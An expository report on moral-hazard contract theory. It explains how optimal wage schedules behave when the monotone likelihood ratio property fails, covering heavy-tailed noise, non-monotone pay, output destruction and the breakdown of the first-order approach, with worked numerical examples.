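# Optimal contracts for a single agent when the monotone likelihood ratio property fails

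## What is the contracting problem, and what does the monotone likelihood ratio property assume?

In economics, moral hazard is the problem of paying someone for work that the payer cannot watch. The principal wants a task done, and the agent does it and bears the burden of the effort. The principal sees only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so pay can depend on the result but not on the effort. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists typical pairs: manager and employee, client and lawyer, patient and doctor, company board and chief executive.

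The economist James Mirrlees began developing the general theory of the best contract for such a relationship in the 1970s. Much of the theory relies on the assumption that a higher result is always stronger evidence of higher effort, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP). Many familiar probability distributions satisfy it, but many others do not. When it fails, the best contract may pay less for a better result, the usual method of calculation loses much of its justification, and economists have complete solutions only for particular cases.

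### The parties, the contract and the constraints

The principal offers a binding contract w(y), which sets the wage for every possible output y. The agent accepts or rejects it. An agent who accepts chooses an action a, usually interpreted as effort, at a private cost c(a). Output then depends on the action and chance, and the principal pays w(y) and keeps the rest. When they sign, both parties know each other's preferences and agree on how effort affects the probability of each output. As Holmström points out, the principal can therefore predict what the agent will do under any contract, even though the action is hidden.

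Luck can be modeled by writing output y as a function of the agent's effort a and a random shock. Any such function implies a probability density over outputs, f(y|a), for each level of effort. Mirrlees dropped the shock and treated the agent as choosing among these distributions directly. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, adopted this formulation because it gives a more intuitive description of the best contract.

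The model requires these densities to cover the same range of outputs for every action. Suppose instead that output equals effort plus a shock spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the principal wants effort a, any output below a proves that the agent did less. The principal can then pay a flat wage for any output of at least a and impose a severe penalty below it. An agent who exerts effort a never incurs the penalty, so the incentive problem disappears. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the assumption of a fixed range restrictive, but it rules out such proof and leaves the interesting case, in which output is only evidence of effort.

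The principal is risk neutral and cares about expected output minus the expected wage. The agent's utility is u(w) − c(a), where u rises with the wage at a diminishing rate, so that the agent dislikes risk. The principal chooses a contract and an intended action a to maximize

∫ (y − w(y)) f(y|a) dy

subject to three conditions:

- Participation: ∫ u(w(y)) f(y|a) dy − c(a) ≥ Ū, where Ū is the reservation utility, the expected utility that the agent must get in order to accept.
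- Incentives: ∫ u(w(y)) f(y|a) dy − c(a) ≥ ∫ u(w(y)) f(y|a′) dy − c(a′) for every other action a′.
- Limited liability: w(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

A flat wage would be the cheapest way to get the agent to accept the contract, since the principal is risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent demands extra pay for bearing risk. But a flat wage gives the agent no reason to do more than the action that takes the least effort. To motivate more effort, the principal has to vary pay with output and compensate the agent for the resulting risk.

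Limited liability is realistic, and it also helps ensure that an optimal contract exists. Mirrlees studied output equal to effort plus normally distributed noise, with no floor on the agent's utility. He showed that if a contract pays a fixed sum above some output cutoff and imposes a fixed punishment below it, the principal can keep lowering the cutoff and making the punishment harsher while the agent still works and still accepts the contract. The punishment becomes so rare that the agent carries almost no risk. The principal's profit gets arbitrarily close to what it would be with observable effort but never reaches it, so no best contract exists. Holmstrom's 1979 article put bounds on the wage to avoid this, and most later work keeps at least the lower bound.

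*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) uses an example in which output is normally distributed, with a mean equal to the agent's action, on the order of $100,000, and a standard deviation of $50,000. The agent has $50,000 of initial wealth and logarithmic utility over total wealth, and the disutility of effort is a²/30,000, where a is the action in thousands of dollars. Without initial wealth, an agent paid a zero wage would have a utility of minus infinity, so the wage floor would not limit the punishment.

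### Splitting the problem in two

The principal has to choose a wage schedule and an action together, and the incentive constraints linking them make the problem awkward to solve. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) separates the two choices. It first finds the cheapest contract that induces each action a, with expected cost C(a). It then chooses the action that maximizes expected output minus C(a).

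The gain comes from a change of variable. Let v(y) = u(w(y)), the utility that the contract delivers at output y, and let the principal choose v instead of w. With the action fixed, participation becomes

∫ v(y) f(y|a) dy ≥ Ū + c(a),

and the incentive constraint against a′ becomes

∫ v(y) [f(y|a) − f(y|a′)] dy ≥ c(a) − c(a′).

Both are linear in v, and so is the wage floor, v(y) ≥ u(0). The wage needed to deliver utility v is the inverse of u, which is convex because u is concave. The principal therefore minimizes a convex cost under linear constraints, so any local minimum is a global one, and each constraint has a multiplier that measures how quickly the principal's cost rises as the constraint tightens. Writing the problem in terms of v relies on utility being separable in pay and effort. If effort changed the value of money to the agent, v would depend on the action as well as on the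 wage.

The second step is a one-dimensional search over actions. It can still be difficult, since C(a) need not be well behaved and for some actions no contract may work. Most of the theory concerns the first step, called the cost-minimization problem, which is hard because a continuous range of actions leaves infinitely many alternatives a′ to rule out, each with its own constraint. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, note that Grossman and Hart's method reduces these constraints to a finite number when output takes finitely many values, but does not apply when output can take infinitely many. The usual shortcut, the first-order approach, keeps only the condition that the agent cannot gain from a very small change of effort.

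### Output as evidence

The cheapest contract depends on output only through likelihood ratios, so their shape governs the shape of pay. For a lower action a_L and a higher action a_H, the likelihood ratio at output y is

f(y|a_H) / f(y|a_L).

Output y is evidence for the higher action if the ratio is above one and for the lower action if it is below one. In the example with a standard deviation of $50,000, the ratio for actions of 100 and 50 is exp((y − 75)/50), with amounts in thousands of dollars. An output of 125 is about 2.7 times as likely under the higher action, and an output of 25 is about 2.7 times as likely under the lower one.

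The score is the version for small changes of effort:

s(y) = f_a(y|a) / f(y|a),

where f_a is the derivative of the density with respect to the action. It gives the proportional change in the likelihood of y when effort rises slightly. For normal output it equals (y − a)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. With a = 100 and σ = 50, an output of 150 has a score of 0.02, so raising the action by one thousand dollars makes that output about 2 percent likelier. The average score is always zero, because the probabilities must still add up to one after effort rises. Holmstrom observed in 1979 that the score is the derivative of the log-likelihood, with effort in the role of the unknown parameter, which is how a statistician would measure the evidence in y about a. There is something odd in this, as his later lecture admits. The principal already knows which action the contract will induce and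 has nothing to infer, yet the best contract looks as if it came from someone trying to find out.

MLRP is a condition on how this evidence varies with output. In its ratio form, it requires that for every pair of actions a_L < a_H, the ratio f(y|a_H)/f(y|a_L) never falls as y rises. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, gives a version without division, which also covers densities that are zero in places: for y < y′,

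f(y|a_H) f(y′|a_L) ≤ f(y|a_L) f(y′|a_H).

In its score form, MLRP requires that, at every action, s(y) never falls as y rises. This is equivalent to the likelihood ratio form when the densities are smooth and positive. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the integral of the scores at all the actions between a_L and a_H, so if none of those scores falls as y rises, the ratio doesn't either. Conversely, the log ratio divided by the gap between a_H and a_L approaches the score as a_H approaches a_L, so if the ratio never falls as y rises, neither does the score. The condition must hold at every action because, if the score is only known to rise with y at the intended action, the likelihood ratio between that action and a distant one may still fall over some range of y.

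Milgrom gave the property a more intuitive meaning in 1981. An observer is unsure of the agent's effort, has a prior belief about it and then sees the output. Output y′ is more favorable than y if, for every prior, seeing y′ leaves the observer with higher beliefs about effort than seeing y, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. This means the observer thinks effort is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold after seeing y′ as after seeing y. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the proof that MLRP holds exactly when every higher output is more favorable than every lower one.

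The monotone likelihood ratio property is much stronger than the idea that effort raises output. If output is effort plus noise, more effort makes output more likely to exceed any given level, whatever the distribution of the noise, but higher output is not necessarily better evidence of effort. Holmström illustrates this with a two-humped density, with one hump for bad times and one for good. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that when the action is 100, output is normally distributed around 50 in bad times and around 150 in good times, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. An output of 140 almost certainly came from good times, where it is below average, so its score is −0.025. An output of 60 almost certainly came from bad times, where it is above average, so its score is +0.025 and it is better evidence of effort than the output of 140.

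### Which kinds of noise satisfy it

Write output as y = a + e, where the noise e has density h. Then f(y|a) = h(y − a). Differentiating with respect to a brings out a minus sign, and the score becomes

s(y) = −h′(y − a) / h(y − a),

which is minus the slope of log h at the point y − a. The score rises with y exactly when the slope of log h falls, and that is the definition of a concave function. So under additive noise, MLRP holds if and only if the logarithm of the noise density is concave, or in the usual phrase, if and only if the noise is log-concave. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, state the equivalence for densities in general, including those with corners where the derivative does not exist.

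This makes the property easy to check, and Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2005), in *Log-concave probability and its applications*, checked many common distributions for it. The scores below come from differentiating log h, where x = y − a is the amount by which output exceeds effort.

| Noise | Score | MLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ² | Holds; the score is a straight line |
| Logistic | tanh(x/2) | Holds; the score levels off at −1 and 1 |
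| Laplace, density proportional to exp(−\|x\|) | −1 if x < 0, +1 if x > 0 | Holds, but only just |
| Student-t with n degrees of freedom | (n + 1)x/(n + x²) | Fails where \|x\| > √n |
| Cauchy | 2x/(1 + x²) | Fails where \|x\| > 1 |
| Equal mix of two normals centred at −m and m | [x − m tanh(mx/σ²)]/σ² | Fails if m > σ |

Laplace noise is a borderline case of log-concavity. Its log density is two straight lines that meet in a peak, so the score takes only two values, and output reveals only whether it fell above or below a. Saumard and Wellner place it in a family of densities proportional to exp(−|x|^r / r), which includes the Laplace at r = 1 and the normal at r = 2. These densities are log-concave when r is at least 1, but not when r is below 1, where the tails are heavier.

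In the Student-t case, extreme outputs provide little information about effort. With three degrees of freedom, the score rises until output is about 1.7 units above effort, then falls back toward zero. An output 10 units above effort has the same score as one 0.3 units above it. An output that high is nearly as likely whatever the agent did, so it is better evidence of luck than of effort. Likewise, a very low output is weaker evidence of shirking than a moderately low one.

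Log-concave densities have a single peak and tails no heavier than exponential ones. Under additive noise, a second peak or a heavier tail therefore rules out MLRP, but a density with one peak and thin tails can also violate it. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 with probability 0.95 and 5 with probability 0.05. The density has one peak and thin far tails, but the score rises to about 2.1 when output is 2.5 units above effort, drops to about 0.2 at 5 units, and then slowly climbs again.

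That example mixes two kinds of luck rather than adding them. If two independent shocks both affect output and each is log-concave, their sum is log-concave too; Saumard and Wellner give several proofs. But averaging two densities can destroy log-concavity. Zou points out that two single-peaked densities with different peaks may average to a density with two peaks. The theory is therefore safe to apply when an agent faces many small independent shocks, but may not be when the shocks come from one of several regimes and nobody records which.

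### When effort does more than shift output

The equivalence between MLRP and a log-concave noise density is specific to additive noise. If effort a multiplies luck X instead, so that output is y = aX with X positive, then log y = log a + log X, which is additive again. Applying an increasing function to output leaves likelihood ratios unchanged, and Liang states the general result that increasing transformations preserve this kind of positive dependence. So in this model MLRP holds if and only if the density of log X is log-concave, whether or not the density of X is.

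Lognormal luck satisfies MLRP when output is y = aX but violates it when output is y = a + X. Its density is not log-concave. For the standard lognormal, log-concavity fails everywhere above 1. But log X is normal, so under y = aX the score is (log y − log a − μ)/(aσ²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of log X, and it always rises with y. Log-concave luck can also violate MLRP under y = aX. If luck has density proportional to exp(−|x − 5|) on the positive numbers, the score falls with output up to y = 5a. In some standard examples, effort is not added to luck. In Holmstrom's 1979 article, a machine repairman's effort a sets the average time until the next breakdown, and these times are exponentially distributed. The score is then (y − a)/a², which rises linearly with y.

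The monotone likelihood ratio property can fail even when output is normally distributed, if effort affects the spread as well as the mean. Suppose the agent can run a safe project carefully, with mean output 100 and standard deviation 30, or neglect it for a gamble with mean 80 and standard deviation 60. An output of 100 is about twice as likely under careful work, but an output of 200 is more than seventeen times as likely under the gamble. A principal who wants the safe project should therefore treat a very high output as a bad sign, even though careful work has the higher mean. The property is likely to fail in this way for fund managers, traders and executives who can choose their own risk.

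Rare large shocks are probably the most common reason the monotone likelihood ratio property fails. The nineteen-in-twenty example could arise from an occasional lawsuit, windfall order or market crash that outweighs the ordinary variation in results. How much such shocks matter depends on what else the principal can observe. If everyone knows that the market crashed, the contract can refer to the crash. The principal can then judge output separately with and without a crash, and the property may hold in each case.

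MLRP fails for a simpler reason when the agent can overshoot a target. For example, a careful buyer keeps stock close to what the shop will sell, and a careful technician keeps a dose close to the prescription. If output is normally distributed around the target, with a spread that shrinks as effort grows, the score is highest at the target and falls on both sides. This failure comes only from how performance is measured, and MLRP holds if the measure is closeness to the target.

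Relabelling outputs restores the property only if one ranking of outputs suits every comparison of actions. For any single pair of actions, one can always rank outputs by their likelihood ratio and call the result performance. With additive Student-t noise, however, the ranking changes with the action, because the output with the highest score always lies √n above the action being considered, so no relabelling restores the property.

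## What does the optimal contract look like when higher output is not always better news?

The optimal wage rises with the strength of the evidence for effort. Without the monotone likelihood ratio property, higher output can be weaker evidence of effort, so the wage can fall as output rises.

### The wage formula

Suppose that the agent has only two actions, high effort a_H and low effort a_L, and that the principal wants high effort. Then there is only one incentive constraint. As before, let v(y) be the utility that the agent gets from the wage at output y, and consider raising it slightly at one output only. Each extra unit of utility costs the principal 1/u′(w(y)) in wages, and the principal pays it with probability density f(y|a_H). The increase makes the contract more attractive to accept, in proportion to f(y|a_H). It also changes the agent's gain from choosing high effort over low,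 in proportion to f(y|a_H) − f(y|a_L), which is negative if low effort makes y more likely. The multipliers λ, on participation, and μ, on incentives, convert these two effects into money. At the optimum, cost and benefit balance at every output:

f(y|a_H) / u′(w(y)) = λ f(y|a_H) + μ [f(y|a_H) − f(y|a_L)].

Dividing by f(y|a_H) gives the wage formula:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ [1 − f(y|a_L)/f(y|a_H)].

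The agent is risk averse, so u′ falls as the wage rises and the left side increases with the wage. The contract therefore adds a bonus to a base wage for outputs that are more likely under high effort, where the bracket is positive, and subtracts a penalty for outputs that are more likely under low effort, where it is negative. If the right side falls below 1/u′(0), the wage floor binds and the agent is paid nothing.

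Holmström argues that both multipliers are positive. If μ were zero, the wage would be the same at every output and the agent would choose low effort. If λ were zero, the agent would get more than the reservation utility, and the principal could save money without changing incentives by lowering v by the same amount at every output. A wage floor can prevent this. If the wage is already zero at some outputs, the principal may have to give the agent more than the reservation utility, and then λ can be zero.

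With a continuous range of actions, suppose that only small deviations bind, as the first-order approach assumes. The incentive condition is then

∫ v(y) f_a(y|a) dy = c′(a).

The same balancing of cost and benefit, with f_a in place of the difference between the two densities, gives

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ s(y).

Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) derives both versions. They agree when the two actions are close together, because 1 − f(y|a − δ)/f(y|a) is approximately δ s(y) for small δ. Holmstrom interpreted the score as a ratio of benefit to cost, because extra utility at output y strengthens incentives in proportion to f_a and costs the principal in proportion to f. This explains why the contract resembles statistical inference.

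Holmstrom also proved that μ is positive in the continuous case, assuming that more effort makes output more likely to exceed any given level. For a fixed action, a simpler argument proves this without that assumption. The score averages zero, so the integral in the incentive condition is the covariance between the score and the agent's utility from pay. This covariance must equal the marginal cost of effort, which is positive. If μ were zero or negative, pay would stay constant or fall as the score rose, and the covariance could not be positive. So μ is positive, and the wage rises with the score whatever the shape of the noise, except where the floor keeps it flat.

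Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, the continuous formula gives a wage that never falls as output rises. With distant deviations, however, the wage may fall. Azevedo and Wolff show that each distant deviation that binds adds a term to the formula, with the same form as the bracket in the two-action version. If the deviation is to a higher action, that term falls as output rises. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, note that when output takes finitely many values and distant deviations matter, the property alone does not guarantee a wage that rises with output.

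Two outputs with the same likelihood ratio earn the same wage, even if one is worth more to the principal. The agent's attitude to risk affects how widely pay varies, but not which outputs earn more. For example, the wage above the floor is linear in the score with logarithmic utility and quadratic with square-root utility. If the principal were risk averse too, the wage would also depend on the value of output, because the two parties would use it to share risk.

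In Holmström's example of good and bad times, the agent earns more for an output of 60, which has the higher score, than for one of 140. Holmström remarked as early as 1979 that examples with two-peaked wage schedules are easy to generate.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose output can be 1, 2 or 3. High effort costs the agent 1 and low effort costs nothing. The agent's utility from pay is the square root of the wage, and the reservation utility is 1. The first four columns of the table describe the outputs, and the last two give the solution.

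| Output | Probability, high effort | Probability, low effort | Likelihood ratio | Utility from pay | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Outputs 1 and 3 have the same likelihood ratio, so they must give the agent the same utility, v₁. Let v₂ be the utility at output 2. Participation requires

0.4v₁ + 0.6v₂ − 1 = 1,

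and the agent is willing to choose high effort if

0.4v₁ + 0.6v₂ − 1 = 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂.

The second equation gives v₂ − v₁ = 2.5. Substituting this into the first gives v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 3, and squaring these gives a wage of 9 at output 2 and 0.25 at outputs 1 and 3. These wages satisfy the formula with λ = 4 and μ = 3. For square-root utility, 1/u′(w) is 2√w, which is 6 at output 2 and 1 at outputs 1 and 3. The brackets are 2/3 and −1 respectively, so the formula gives the same values, 4 + 3(2/3) = 6 and 4 + 3(−1) = 1.

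The expected wage is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.5. If the principal could observe effort, a flat wage of 4 would be enough, since √4 − 1 = 1. The extra 1.5 compensates the agent for risk and, with square-root utility, equals the variance of the agent's utility from pay.

High effort here makes output more predictable but leaves its average at 2. It can still be worth paying for. If the three outputs bring in revenues of 0, 30 and 32, perhaps because few customers want a third unit, high effort raises expected revenue by 5.6, from 18.8 to 24.4, and raises the expected wage by 4.5, from 1 to 5.5.

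The wage can also fall as output rises when effort makes higher output more likely. In an example of Stole's, the three outputs have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. High effort makes output more likely to reach at least 2 and more likely to reach 3. But the middle output is four times as likely under low effort as under high, while the lowest output is only 1.25 times as likely. With the same utility function, effort costs and reservation utility as before, the optimal wages are about 2.04, 0 (the wage floor) and 8.16, so the agent earns more for the lowest output than for the middle one.

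Risk aversion keeps these contracts from being more extreme. Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, considers a risk-neutral agent who cannot receive a negative wage and whose participation constraint does not bind. The principal then pays only at the output with the highest likelihood ratio, because the expected wage from paying only at an output with ratio r is cr/(r − 1), where c is the cost of effort, and this falls as r rises. In the first example, the principal would pay 2.5 for output 2 and nothing for either 1 or 3, at an expected cost of 1.5.

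### Extreme results under heavy-tailed noise

For Student-t noise with d degrees of freedom, adding a scale σ changes the score to

s(y) = (d + 1)(y − a) / [dσ² + (y − a)²].

The score now peaks at y = a + σ√d, where it equals (d + 1)/(2σ√d), and has a matching trough at y = a − σ√d. Far out in both tails, it shrinks toward zero, roughly like (d + 1)/(y − a). If only small deviations bind, the wage for an extreme result in either direction therefore approaches the wage for output equal to the intended action a.

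Cauchy noise is the case d = 1. With σ = 1, the score is 1 when output is one unit above the target and about 0.2 when it is ten units above, because a result that extreme is mostly luck. If the agent does one unit less work than intended, the chance that output is more than ten units above the target falls only from 3.2 to 2.9 percent. Under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same reduction in work cuts the chance of a result more than three units above the target by a factor of more than forty.

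The optimal contract for Cauchy noise can be solved exactly in a simple case. Suppose that σ is still 1 and utility is still the square root of pay, that effort costs a²/4, and that the intended action is 1 and the reservation utility is 1.75. The optimal contract gives the agent utility 2 + s(y) from pay. The 2 covers the reservation utility and the effort cost of 0.25, and the score term s(y) makes the agent's marginal gain from effort equal its marginal cost at the intended action.

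| Output minus target | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wage | 3.2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 |

An agent whose output falls ten units short of the target is paid more than three times as much as one whose output falls one unit short. The agent still cannot gain from a distant deviation, because choosing action a gives him 2 + 2(a − 1)/[4 + (a − 1)²] − a²/4, which is highest at a = 1. But the example covers only the cost-minimization problem. A Cauchy distribution has no mean, so a principal who cares about expected output could not go on to choose the best action.

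The falling part of the schedule matters more when output lands there more often. Output exceeds the peak 25 percent of the time under Cauchy noise, 9 percent with three degrees of freedom and about half a percent with ten. As d grows, the peak moves outward and the distribution approaches the normal, for which the score always increases with output.

*The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game* (Flannery and Roberts, 2018) mentions a similar case in business, in which a firm makes record profits because demand surges or a competitor drops out of the market. A bonus for record profits could then reward employees for something they did little to cause.

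### Would the agent destroy output?

An agent who earns less for producing more has a reason to produce less or appear to produce less. A salesperson can delay an order until next month, a farmer can leave part of the crop in the field, and a manager can spend surplus profit on something useless. In the first three-output example, an agent who has produced 3 units can raise the wage from 0.25 to 9 by throwing one unit away.

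If the agent can always turn an output of 3 into 2, pay gives the agent a utility of 0.5 when output is 1, and a utility of 3 when output is higher. High effort then gives the agent 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.5, while low effort gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2. The agent therefore chooses low effort, and the principal still pays 5.5 on average.

The usual reply is to require that w never fall as output rises. Holmström credits the argument to Innes (1990). Suppose the agent can secretly destroy output at no cost. Under any contract, an agent who produces y will then present whichever output up to y pays the most. The agent's wage after producing y is therefore the highest wage for any output up to y, which never falls as y rises. The principal could offer that schedule openly. The agent would choose the same effort and get the same pay, and no output would be destroyed. So the principal loses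 nothing by considering only nondecreasing contracts.

Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, express the same idea in terms of effort costs. If an agent can dispose of output freely and privately, a worse distribution of output never costs the agent more than a better one, because the agent can produce the better one and discard some output. Other kinds of manipulation restrict the contract further. Stole points out that if many agents, such as sharecroppers, can trade output among themselves, they can exploit any nonlinearity in pay, so the contract must be linear.

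If the agent can destroy output, inducing high effort can be expensive for the principal, because a nondecreasing wage cannot penalize a high output that is evidence of low effort. In the three-output example, the cheapest nondecreasing contract that induces high effort pays 0, 25 and 25. It can reward the agent only for producing at least 2 units, and high effort raises the chance of that only from 0.6 to 0.8. The expected wage rises from 5.5 to 20, and the agent's expected utility, net of effort, is 3 instead of the required 1. With revenues of 0, 30 and 32, the principal would do better to pay a flat wage of 1 and accept low effort.

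The case for the rule is weaker if the agent loses something by destroying output, because he will then tolerate a wage that falls slowly. It is also weaker if destruction is easy to detect, and a principal who can count the stock or audit the accounts may not need the rule at all. Where the rule applies, it makes the wage flat where it would otherwise fall. Under Student-t noise, if only small deviations bind, the best nondecreasing wage is flat for very low outputs, rises in the middle and is flat again for very high ones. This resembles the executive bonus that Holmström describes as common, which is linear over a range of performance and capped at both ends, although companies may have other reasons for the caps.

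Ke and Ryan observe that contracts that pay less for higher output are rare in practice, and Holmström calls them empirically implausible. He also doubts the basic model more broadly, because piece rates are common in very different kinds of work and he thinks the likelihood ratios in those kinds of work cannot all be similar enough to explain this.

Fear that agents will destroy output may not be the only reason such contracts are rare. Flannery and Roberts ran a laboratory experiment in which agents could not destroy anything. Students acting as principals set the agent's pay for low, medium and high revenue (12, 36 and 48). The agent could spend 12 on effort to turn a three-quarters chance of low revenue into a three-quarters chance of medium revenue. The chance of high revenue was one quarter either way, so paying for it gave the agent no reason to work. For a risk-neutral agent, the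 best contract paid 16 for medium revenue and nothing for low or high. It gave the principal an expected profit of 27, compared with 21 from paying nothing and getting no effort.

Principals offered contracts that paid less for a better result only 15 percent of the time when the agent was another student, and 33 percent of the time when the agent was a computer that maximized its expected earnings. Concern about how people would react may explain part of that gap. But even with a computer, two thirds of the contracts did not pay less for a better result, which suggests that many principals did not think of doing so or did not see the advantage. Human agents also often worked for contracts that only covered the cost of their effort, even when they would have earned more by shirking. As a result, principals earned more with human agents than with computers, despite offering them fewer of the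 theoretically best contracts.

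## Why does the first-order approach break down?

The wage formula 1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ s(y) takes for granted that an agent who cannot gain from a small change of effort cannot gain from a large one either. The first-order approach behind it replaces all the incentive constraints with one equation, which makes the agent's expected utility flat at the intended action a₀:

∫ v(y) f_a(y|a₀) dy = c′(a₀).

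Replacing the incentive constraints with the agent's first-order condition gives the relaxed problem. If the agent's expected utility is smooth in effort, its slope is zero at any interior action he chooses, so every contract that induces such an action satisfies the condition. Other contracts can satisfy it too, so the principal's best payoff in the relaxed problem is at least as high as in the original problem. If the relaxed solution satisfies all the original constraints, it is optimal, which can be checked by plotting the agent's expected utility against effort under that contract.

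The solution to the relaxed problem often violates the original incentive constraint. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, calls the approach "generally invalid". The action that satisfies the agent's first-order condition may minimize the agent's utility, or it may be only a local maximum, with a distant action giving the agent more. The true optimum may also fail to satisfy the first-order conditions of the relaxed problem.

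### Flat points that the agent would not choose

An example from Ke and Ryan reduces the contract to a single number z. The agent chooses an action a between −2 and 2 and gets utility −za − (a² − 1)², while the principal gets za − 2a². The agent's first-order condition is z = 4a(1 − a²). Substituting this into the principal's utility gives 2a² − 4a⁴, which is highest at a = 1/2 and a = −1/2. So one solution of the relaxed problem is z = 3/2 and a = 1/2, which would give the principal a utility of 0.25.

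The second derivative of the agent's utility is 4 − 12a², which equals 1 at a = 1/2, so the intended action is a local minimum. With z = 3/2, there is a local maximum nearby, at about 0.65, but the agent's best action is about −1.15, which gives the principal a payoff of −4.4. The principal does best with z = 0, where the agent chooses 1 or −1 and the principal's payoff is −2.

Requiring the second derivative to be zero or negative would rule out the minimum but only move the recommended action to about 0.58. When z is positive, the agent prefers −a to a for every positive a, because switching adds 2za to his utility and leaves the effort cost unchanged. The slope and curvature at one action don't show whether a distant action is better.

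When the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) fails, the agent may have a particular reason to deviate a long way. The earlier contract for Cauchy noise induced an action of 1, and the agent had no profitable deviation. Keep the same effort cost of a²/4 and reservation utility of 1.75, but let the intended action be 3. The relaxed problem gives the agent utility 4 + 3s(y) from pay, and his expected utility from effort a is

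4 + 6(a − 3)/[4 + (a − 3)²] − a²/4.

The agent's expected payoff has a local maximum of 1.75 at a = 3, but it equals 2.62 at a = 0, so the agent exerts no effort. The expected score is −0.5 for an agent who falls two units short of the intended effort and −0.46 for one who falls three units short. The expected penalty therefore stops growing while the agent continues to save effort. With normal noise, the expected score would keep falling in proportion to the shortfall.

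### An optimum that the first-order conditions miss

The best-known counterexample comes from Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, which had circulated since 1975. The contract is again a number z. The principal wants to minimize

(z − 2)² + (a − 1)²,

where the agent chooses a to minimize

−z exp(−(a + 1)²) − exp(−(a − 1)²).

The agent's payoff, which is minus this second expression, has two peaks when z is near 1. The peak near a = −1 has a height of about z, and the peak near a = 1 has a height of about 1. The principal would like z = 2 and a = 1, but the agent chooses the higher peak, which is near a = 1 when z is below 1 and near a = −1 when z is above 1. At z = 1 the peaks are equally high, at a ≈ 0.957 and a ≈ −0.957, and the agent is willing to choose the one the principal prefers. The principal therefore raises z to 1 but no further, since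 the agent would then switch to the peak near a = −1. The solution is about (z, a) = (1, 0.957), and the principal's loss is 1.002.

The agent's first-order condition works out as

z = [(1 − a)/(1 + a)] exp(4a).

The true optimum satisfies this equation, so it is a feasible point of the relaxed problem. But the curve that the equation describes continues smoothly past z = 1, where its points are still local maxima of the agent's utility but the agent prefers a different action. At the optimum, moving along the curve toward higher z reduces the principal's loss at a rate of about 2 per unit of z. The optimum is therefore not a stationary point of the relaxed problem, since that would require a rate of zero. Rogerson makes the general point that necessary conditions for solving the relaxed problem need not be necessary in the true one.

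Solving the relaxed problem gives z ≈ 1.99 and a ≈ 0.895, with a predicted loss of only 0.011. But if the principal offers z = 1.99, the agent will choose a ≈ −0.98, and the loss will be 3.9. The principal could instead list all the stationary points of the relaxed problem and discard those from which the agent would deviate. Only one remains, at (z, a) ≈ (1.98, −0.98), and its loss is also 3.9, nearly four times the smallest loss the principal could achieve.

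*Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by comparing the curve of stationary points with the agent's actual choices. Near the optimum, the two agree for z up to 1 but not beyond it, so the paper's method searches only from the side where they agree. Mirrlees addressed the failure by restoring some of the missing incentive constraints, now known as no-jump constraints.

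Both the example and the remedies presuppose that the agent's utility is smooth. If effort shifts the range of possible outputs, the true optimum may not be feasible in the relaxed problem. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) gives an example in which output is effort plus exponentially distributed noise, the effort cost is a²/2, the reservation utility is 1, and both parties are risk neutral. A bonus of 1.5 for any output of at least 1 is optimal. The agent's best effort is then 1, where the agent's utility has a kink and its slope changes from 0.5 to −1 without being zero. The relaxed problem excludes all bonuses of this form. The best linear contract, which gives the agent about 73 percent of output, yields the principal only 0.46, compared with 0.5 from the bonus. The rest of this report assumes a fixed range of outputs, which rules this problem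 out.

### Rogerson's conditions

Economists responded to Mirrlees by looking for conditions under which a flat point must be the agent's best action. The simplest conditions, due to Mirrlees and Rogerson, make the agent's expected utility concave in effort. A concave function has no minimum or second peak inside its range, so it is at its maximum wherever it is flat.

Let F(y|a) be the probability that output is at most y, and let ȳ be the highest possible output. Integrating the agent's expected utility by parts gives

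U(a) = v(ȳ) − ∫ v′(y) F(y|a) dy − c(a).

The contract is fixed when the agent chooses effort, so only F and c depend on a. Differentiating twice gives

U″(a) = −∫ v′(y) F_aa(y|a) dy − c″(a).

If MLRP holds, the score rises with output and the wage rises with the score, so v′(y) is never negative. If F(y|a) is also convex in a at every output, F_aa is never negative, so the integral is zero or positive. With a convex effort cost, U″ is then zero or negative at every action, and the first-order approach is valid.

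The second assumption, the convexity of the distribution function condition, is that effort raises the chance of exceeding any given output at a diminishing rate. Rogerson describes it as a form of stochastic diminishing returns to scale.

The argument works only if the multiplier μ is positive, since otherwise the wage would not rise with the score. Jung, Kim and Lee (2023), in *A Proxy-Contract Based Approach to the First-Order Approach in Agency Models*, point out that Mirrlees and Holmstrom originally proved that μ is positive by assuming that the first-order approach was valid, so their proofs cannot help to justify the approach. The covariance argument avoids this circularity because it uses only the flatness equation and the wage formula, both of which belong to the relaxed problem.

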